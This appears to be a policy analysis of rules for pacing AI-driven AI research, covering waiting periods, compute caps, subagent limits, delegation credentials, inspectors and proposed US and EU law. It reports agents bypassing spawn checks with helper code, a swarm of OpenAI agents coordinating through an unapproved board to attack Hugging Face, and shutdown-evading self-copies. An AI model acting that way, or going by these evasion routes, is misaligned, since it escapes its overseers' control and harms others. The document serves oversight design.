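| AI research only | Mostly avoids it | Partly avoids it | Doesn't avoid it | AI research or other programming |
| Internal use at AI companies only | Mostly avoids it | Avoids it only for customers | Doesn't avoid it | Internal work or work from outside |
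| Safety work exempt | Avoids it for some security work | Mostly avoids it | Doesn't avoid it | Safety or capabilities |

No narrower rule helps much with competition, because AI research is what the companies and countries are competing in.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

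Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with safety and security work exempt. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), that even this prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The limit also gives people more time to study the new model.

A waiting period applies to the newest model but doesn't limit the number of agents. A company could spend the whole wait running a million agents on its previous model, which may be only slightly worse. This is the main reason forecasts show only a modest delay in AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

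Lifland, who uses the group's own modeling, expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The estimates are very uncertain, and their rough agreement isn't strong evidence because they come from the same family of models.

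Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Even if every generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

The length of a wait is easy to measure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule under which the wait would begin when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

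It's harder to say when a new model is "significantly" more capable. A company might make many small improvements, each too minor to trigger a wait. annawang's version compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so the small improvements would eventually add up. An exemption broader than safety testing would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as AI research.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, making companies wait until a model is at least nine months old before using it for AI research. This would burden companies little if AI improves slowly and have a large effect if it improves quickly, so people who disagree about the speed of progress might accept it.

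### Limits on inference compute

A limit on inference compute restricts how much work AI can do, whether humans or other AIs direct it. In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre describes several controls that manufacturers could build into AI chips. A metered chip would stop after a licensed amount of training or inference and need new permission to continue. Chips could also be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. A speed limit would stop a model from running faster than a set rate.

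Aguirre also proposes legal caps on computation, starting at 10^27 total operations behind any output and 10^20 operations per second. The rate cap would cover a whole system of connected models and software, so nobody would have to decide which parts of it were subagents.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second would still allow about a million agents to run at once, if each token takes a trillion operations and each agent handles 100 tokens a second (both rough assumptions). The limit is meant to prevent superintelligence. A regulator who wanted to hold a system to 1,000 agents would need a limit a thousand times lower.

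*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit that doesn't need new chips. A company would log every job in GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. It would then move computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers. In the paper's example, an AI company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year.

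This kind of cap covers experiments as well as agents, so a company couldn't make up for lost labor by running more experiments.

GPU-hours are easy to count, but it is harder to tell what they were used for. Dean and Larsen admit that it's "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work. They worry most about evasions such as misclassifying this work and moving it to outside computers. They argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%. A limit on all inference would avoid the need to sort jobs by purpose, but it would also restrict AI use by hospitals and online shops.

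Like a token budget, a compute limit would have to shrink as AI became more efficient. Aguirre also expects that as hardware gets faster, the rules will cover smaller and smaller clusters, or even single chips. AI Futures Project points out that a constant percentage cap causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, though delay is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

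elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research compute as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, their post favors combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Bans on AI that improves itself

A ban on self-improving AI would target the feedback loop itself. Aguirre writes in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems that can "autonomously self-improve", along with other intrinsically dangerous systems, such as self-replicating ones.

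Deciding where self-improvement starts is difficult. Amodei describes a spectrum: at one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and write code that filters data, and at the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. A ban on the whole spectrum would forbid ordinary engineering. If the ban covered only the far end, a company might evade it by having one employee approve each step.

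Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. An orchestrator that speeds up a training program doesn't change its own weights. If the program later trains that orchestrator's replacement, the agent has improved itself only if the new model counts as the same "self". Two companies' models could also improve each other without either improving itself.

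| Rule | Target | What it must define | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The newest model | A much stronger model; AI research | Research continues on older models |
| Limit on compute | The amount of AI work | Units of compute; their purpose, if only research counts | Efficiency improves, or companies misclassify jobs |
| Ban on self-improvement | The feedback loop | The "self"; how much human involvement is enough | It covers too much or almost nothing |
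| Limit on orchestration | AI work that people don't direct | A subagent; who started it | Companies use scripts, shared records or better single agents |

### Why limit orchestration instead?

A limit on orchestration applies to models that companies have already trained, so it would still work after a waiting period had ended, or if a company already had a model that was dangerous in large numbers. It's also easy to adjust, because a company can change a cap on subagents without replacing any chips. A regulator could lower the cap after an incident and raise it once people understood the cause.

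Metered inference has both of these advantages too, because Aguirre's permissions would also apply to existing models and a regulator could change the amounts. But a limit on orchestration can also target large numbers of agents running without supervision. Suppose 100 engineers each direct ten agents, while elsewhere one orchestrator runs 1,000 agents overnight. The two groups may use the same amount of compute, in which case a compute limit would treat them the same, even though a mistake by the orchestrator could spread through hundreds of tasks before anyone noticed.

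This is the best argument for limiting orchestration, and the danger from swarms seems to support it. But a ban on agents directing other agents might not have prevented the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, because nobody had set up any of those agents to direct the others. A cap on how many agents could run in a shared environment would have been more likely to prevent it.

However, compute is easier to count and harder to relabel. Reading the 10,000 logs in the earlier example uses the same number of tokens whatever the company calls the recipient. To get around a limit on total compute, the company would need chips that the auditor didn't know about.

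A limit on orchestration might also need compute accounting to be enforceable. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research need it, including delays in using new models, because a company could otherwise break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. A company could hide an orchestrator in the same way. If regulators have to count compute anyway, they might as well limit it directly.

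The case against using a limit on orchestration to slow AI research seems stronger than the case for it. Such a limit makes more sense as an addition to a compute limit, aimed at large groups of unsupervised agents. The accounting logs that Dean and Larsen propose could help with this, since they would record which agent started each research job.

### Supporters and critics of pacing

Many people who build AI support pacing in some form. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk. Parekh reports that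 Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

The statement doesn't specify any limit on agents directing other agents. Neither do Amodei's five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit, and thresholds that would block the training or use of models unless safety improves to match. AI Futures Project's long list of options includes restricting the use of AI in AI research, but not restricting delegation between agents specifically. annawang comes somewhat closer, citing swarms as one reason waiting periods may have to grow longer. Reece reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes.

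Some people who want to slow AI think these plans are too weak. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Häggström wants AI companies to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles as a minimum for legislation but calls the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try pacing soon, but complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

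Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but serves as a barrier to competitors.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also reportedly suspects a political motive behind the alarm about AI (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, Sacks objected that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models, could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an edge (EconoTimes,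 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

None of these objections is about orchestration, but the one about smaller developers would apply to limits that tie AI work to the number of people a company employs, because those limits favor companies that already have many employees. Under a cap of 20 agents per person, a company with 2,000 researchers could run 40,000 agents and a startup with ten could run 200. Without the cap, the startup could rent as many agents as it could afford.

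## How compliance could be checked and what present law provides

A company could easily break a cap on subagents if the only evidence of compliance were a setting in its own software. Someone outside the company would have to count the agents, or at least be able to check the company's count. Several parties hold records that could help, including the user who runs the agent software and the cloud operator that rents out the computers, but most see only part of what happens.

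### Where someone could count agents

The agent software, or harness, is the most direct place to check compliance. Every ordinary request to start a subagent passes through it, so it can record which agent made the request, what task that agent assigned and how many levels down the new agent is. It can also refuse the request. But the harness often runs on the user's own machine, and a user who can edit it can remove the limit.

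The agent might get around the limit too. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent that can write code could use it to bypass a check inside its own process. Removing the spawning tool works better than telling the agent not to spawn, but the agent could still write a helper program that calls the model directly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a separate program outside the agent that checks each proposed action against what the agent has already done. Such a program could allow an agent's first 20 subagents and refuse the 21st. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments.

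The model provider's servers are harder for the user to tamper with. An agent that uses a hosted model has to send its text there, so the provider knows the key that identifies the customer's account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. With this information the provider can enforce a token budget for each account, but it can't count subagents, because a harness on the customer's machine can send a subagent's requests in the same form as the main agent's.

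The provider could still make a good guess. A simple agent waits for one reply before it sends its next request, so 50 simultaneous requests under one key suggest about 50 agents, though they could also come from 50 customers of an online shop that uses a single key. The text is a better clue because an orchestrator's instructions appear in the model's output and, moments later, at the start of a new conversation, where the provider could match them. A company could avoid this by sending its subagents' requests through a second account or another provider.

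A cloud operator knows who rents its machines, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but encryption normally hides what the data contains. A thousand chips running research agents can look much the same to the operator as a thousand chips answering customers' questions. Its bills are therefore a good check on total computing power but a poor way to count agents. They are also not always an independent check, because some cloud operators develop AI themselves and some AI companies have their own data centers.

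The company that develops the model has the fullest records. Its job scheduler, login records and code history can show who started a job, which agent asked for it and often what it was for. But the company also controls all of these records, and may not read them in time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites METR's finding that in the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes a Washington Post report that OpenAI unraveled the agents' work only after the attack was over. A log of spawn requests might not have helped, because the agents coordinated without an orchestrator.

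| Place | What an inspector could learn | What would be missing | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Spawn requests, tasks, depth | Agents that other programs start | The user or employer |
| Model provider's servers | Account keys, tokens, timing, text | Which requests come from subagents; work on other providers' models | The provider |
| Cloud operator | Chips, hours, network traffic | The content and purpose of the work | The operator |
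| Developer's internal systems | People, jobs, agents and often purpose | Work on undisclosed or outside computers | The developer |

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's servers. No account key connects the user to the developer, the developer can't withdraw the model later, and the user can delete any limit in the harness. If the user rents computers, the cloud operator still has billing records, but if the user owns them, a technical limit would have to be in the hardware, as with metered chips.

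Small violations would be nearly impossible to catch, but a regulator could reasonably hope to find large ones. On the rough assumptions used earlier for Aguirre's computing limits, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could run about ten agents. A hidden group of 20 agents would need only two chips, while 100,000 agents would need about 10,000, which at roughly a kilowatt each would draw as much power as a small town.

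An AI company that uses its own model for research is in a similar position to someone who has downloaded a model. It has the weights, it can edit the harness, and no outside provider handles its requests. But regulators know where the large AI companies are and can send inspectors.

### Records that follow each delegation

An inspector's job would be much easier if every agent carried proof of who started it. This requires an identifier for each agent, its parent's identifier, a digitally signed grant of permissions, and a log of its actions. The signer uses a secret key to sign the grant, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

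*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, the Agent Identity Protocol. A person, or a system acting for that person, signs the first grant, which lists what the first agent may do, how much it may spend, how many further levels of delegation it may create and when the grant expires. An agent that delegates adds a signed section for its subagent. This section must state the purpose, and it can keep or reduce the permissions but not widen them. A short-lived subagent gets a new key and a grant that typically lasts minutes.

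Suppose the researcher with the slow training program uses such a system. She authorizes an orchestrator, the orchestrator starts a subagent to speed up data loading, and that subagent starts a tester.

| | Orchestrator | Data-loading subagent | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Parent and signer | The researcher | A1 | A2 |
| Permissions | Edit any code, run tests, delegate | Edit loading code, run tests, delegate | Run tests |
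| Spending ceiling | $50 | $10 | $1 |
| Further levels allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expires | 5:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. |

When A3 asks a server to run a test, the server checks each grant in the chain, starting with A3's. It confirms that A2 signed A3's grant, that A2 was allowed to run tests, that $1 is no more than $10, and that 1:30 comes before 3:00. It then compares A2's grant with A1's in the same way, and confirms that the researcher signed A1's. If every check passes, the test runs and A3 logs the result and the cost.

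The server would not let A3 edit the loading code, even though A2 is allowed to. It would also reject a grant from A2 that lasted until 4:00, because A2's own permission ends at 3:00. If A3 tried to start a fourth agent, that agent's chain would be one level too long.

These checks are fast. In a test with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prakash's system added about 2.4 milliseconds to a job that took 2.7 seconds. Prakash also tried 100 times to delegate beyond the permitted depth. The system rejected every attempt, while an ordinary signed web credential, which has no field for depth, stopped none. Because Prakash designed both the attacks and the system, these results are weak evidence of what a determined company could do.

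Similar designs include features that a regulator might want:

- *xChk* (2026) requires every agent's chain to begin with a human user, which would help to enforce a cap on each person's agents.
- *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types before one may delegate to the other. With no rule that lets research agents delegate, they couldn't. It also checks whether anyone has revoked any grant in the chain.
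- *Overlaying Governance* includes delegation that is valid only if several parties approve it. One of them could be an outside inspector.

Small details can undo such a system. *NostrAgent* (2026) specifies seven checks on each grant, including one that the subagent's list of resources fits inside its parent's. But an empty list fits inside any other, and in *NostrAgent*'s format it means no restriction. A carelessly written program could therefore accept a blank list and give the subagent access to everything.

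### Why a chain of grants doesn't count agents

A valid chain shows the path from one agent up to a person, but not how many other agents have the same parent. The orchestrator in the example could start a thousand subagents, each with a valid chain.

Spending limits have the same problem. If the orchestrator signed 20 grants of $10 each, each would be within the $50 ceiling, but together they would allow $200 of spending. Prakash states that the ceiling applies to each grant separately and that other software has to enforce the total.

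A depth limit can be enforced with grants alone, but a cap on fan-out or on the total number of agents needs a shared register. Each new agent would have to get its identifier from the register, which would stop issuing identifiers once the cap was reached. The model's servers would have to reject any request without a registered identifier. Otherwise a company could leave the extra agents unregistered, or let several agents use one identifier.

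Registers become harder to run when agents work for different companies. In the earlier example, company A's agent hired company B's, which hired company C's. Tomašev and colleagues note that A may have no contract with C, and that B may not want to reveal its supplier. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, for instance that C finished a subtask with a quality score of 0.87 and used five GPU-hours. A then has to trust B's monitoring, which an independent body could certify. Such reports could supply the figures needed for a shared compute budget.

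A signature shows who made a report but not whether it's true. In Prakash's system, only the agent itself vouches for its results and costs unless the agent that hired it or an outside checker also signs. For checking a pacing limit, the hiring agent's signature adds little when both agents belong to a company that wants to exceed the limit.

Grants could also help stop a group of agents. Tomašev and colleagues want suspicious behavior to invalidate permissions all the way down the chain. Prakash mostly relies on grants that expire within an hour, so a group loses access to its tools if nobody renews its grants. That is simpler, but a thousand agents could do a lot in an hour.

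Few current systems have any of this. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, none of which checked who was connecting. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace an agent's actions to its identity and then to the person who delegated the authority. Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

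### Inspectors inside AI companies

Someone needs to check the records a company keeps about itself. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They could read job logs and internal messages, look at code and talk to staff.

An evaluator could check a limit on delegation by drawing research jobs at random and tracing each one back to a person. If 5% of jobs broke the rule, a sample of 60 would contain at least one violation 95% of the time. This only works if the list of jobs is complete, so the evaluator would also compare the list with the company's total computing use. If the company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a month and the listed jobs account for 9 million, a tenth of the computing is missing from the list. The evaluator could also try to start one more subagent than the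 limit allows and see whether the system refuses.

Evaluators would be most useful for cases that software can't settle. An evaluator who finds a script that starts 20 agents every night can question the engineer about who wrote it and whether anyone reads the results. Someone who knows the code could also recognize a subagent that the company has relabeled as a text function, or a shared file used to coordinate agents in place of an orchestrator.

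Evaluators could verify much less about work elsewhere. An evaluator at company A has no access to a contractor's computers or to an undisclosed data center. Examining payments to suppliers and questioning staff might reveal them, but a company determined to hide them could keep the evaluator away from the few people who knew.

METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot inside a company, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from the public. Evaluators could instead report confidentially to a regulator. They would also need protection against losing access if they find a violation, and a company has little reason to offer that protection voluntarily.

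Periodic audits are a weaker alternative. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An annual audit could confirm that a company has a working register of agents. But an employee can quickly raise a cap and lower it again before the audit, so the auditor would need a log of changes that the company couldn't edit.

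### What American bills would require

The bill that comes closest to regulating delegation between agents is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which is about shopping and social media. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American users. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and act in the user's interest.

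The draft also bars an agent from transferring the authority a user has given it unless the user has granted "express, specific, and revocable authorization". Whoever receives that authority has the same duties as the original agent, so if a shopping agent hands a purchase to a second agent, the second would need the user's authorization to hand it to a third.

It's unclear whether the ban covers an agent's own subagents. It applies to transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, a company could let its shopping agent pass authority to any number of the company's own subagents. If it applies only to AI systems, the company would need permission even for those. The first reading fits the draft's purpose better, since a user probably cares more about which company has her password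 than about how many agents it uses.

On either reading, the user can authorize the delegation, and the rule sets no maximum. The rule covers only the transfer of authority, so it may not apply to a subagent that compares prices without access to the user's account. The bill would not cover an AI company's research agents unless they acted for consumers on these platforms.

Senator Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it is before the Senate's commerce committee and doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user. The June draft would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifiable delegation, including limited, revocable credentials and auditable records. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into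 agentic AI regulation* points out that the draft depends on conditions that don't exist yet.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It would have NIST write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and shutting out agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the standards would show organizations how to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems and verify who built and runs each one. A cap on agents would need such an inventory, but the bill doesn't limit how many agents an inventory can list. Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organizations. The pressure to comply would fall on federal contractors. NIST would have a year to write the standards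 after the bill became law.

Another bill, proposed in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, Axios reports. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, describes penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Companies would need the technical ability to stop a model and suspend risky accounts or uses. The department might conceivably order a company to run fewer agents, but the bill is meant for emergencies rather than for holding research to a steady pace.

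The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. Reason magazine reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The official summary from Sanders's office doesn't list those traits. It gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would have companies remove: subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Creating other agents isn't one of them. The act would presumably cover an agent that started copies of itself to survive a shutdown, but for subverting the shutdown rather than for creating the copies.

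The summary's definition of superintelligence might include some groups of agents. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If an orchestrator with a thousand subagents met this standard but no single agent did, whether the ban applied would depend on whether the group counted as one system. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had written its rules, which would slow AI research far more than a cap on subagents would.

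### How the EU AI Act treats chains of agents

The EU AI Act is in force, but its obligations for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act divides responsibility among the companies that provide models, those that provide AI systems built on them, and the people or organizations that use the systems. The Act has no separate legal role for an orchestrator. When one company's agent hires another's, each company's duties depend on what it built or used, not on which agent gave the instructions.

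A chain of agents can still change who is responsible. Suppose a university's orchestrator has a company's general-purpose agent rank applicants. Access to education is one of the Act's high-risk areas. If the university has changed the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the university becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original company has to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would make it hard to avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer alone.

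Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division of responsibility harder to apply. The company that provides the model can't foresee every combination of tools and agents that customers will build, and the customers know little about the model. Each may lack information it needs from the other.

A voluntary code of practice comes closer to addressing delegation. It explains how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply. Under the code, providers have to test models with the tools and software that agents use. They consider sources of risk such as coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems, and they must always assess loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to restrict the model or hold it back. The code doesn't limit the number of subagents, but a company could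 do so as one of its safeguards.

### Why these laws wouldn't pace research

No law in force in the EU, the United States, China or Singapore appears to cap how many agents an AI agent may start. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, but these deal with published safety plans and incident reports. California's older rules on subagents apply to people and companies that act for others. The recommendations from the May 2026 meeting in Singapore aren't binding.

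The bills have other purposes. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) lists protecting users' privacy and showing websites that an agent has valid authorization. Gottheimer and Lawler want organizations to find and remove dangerous agents on their networks. NIST's project is partly about accountability, meaning the ability to trace an action to the person responsible.

An AI company could meet the aims of consumer protection, security and accountability and still have 10,000 subagents working overnight on its next model. The company would have authorized each subagent, its security team would have a complete inventory, and every action could be traced to a named researcher who could stop the whole group. Those aims give little reason to object to the number of subagents.

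Better records might even lead companies to delegate more. Tomašev and colleagues want delegation to work reliably across very large networks of agents, and they present monitoring and limited permissions as ways to achieve this. A company that can trace a mistake to one subagent, and knows the subagent couldn't have affected anything else, has less reason to keep its teams of agents small.
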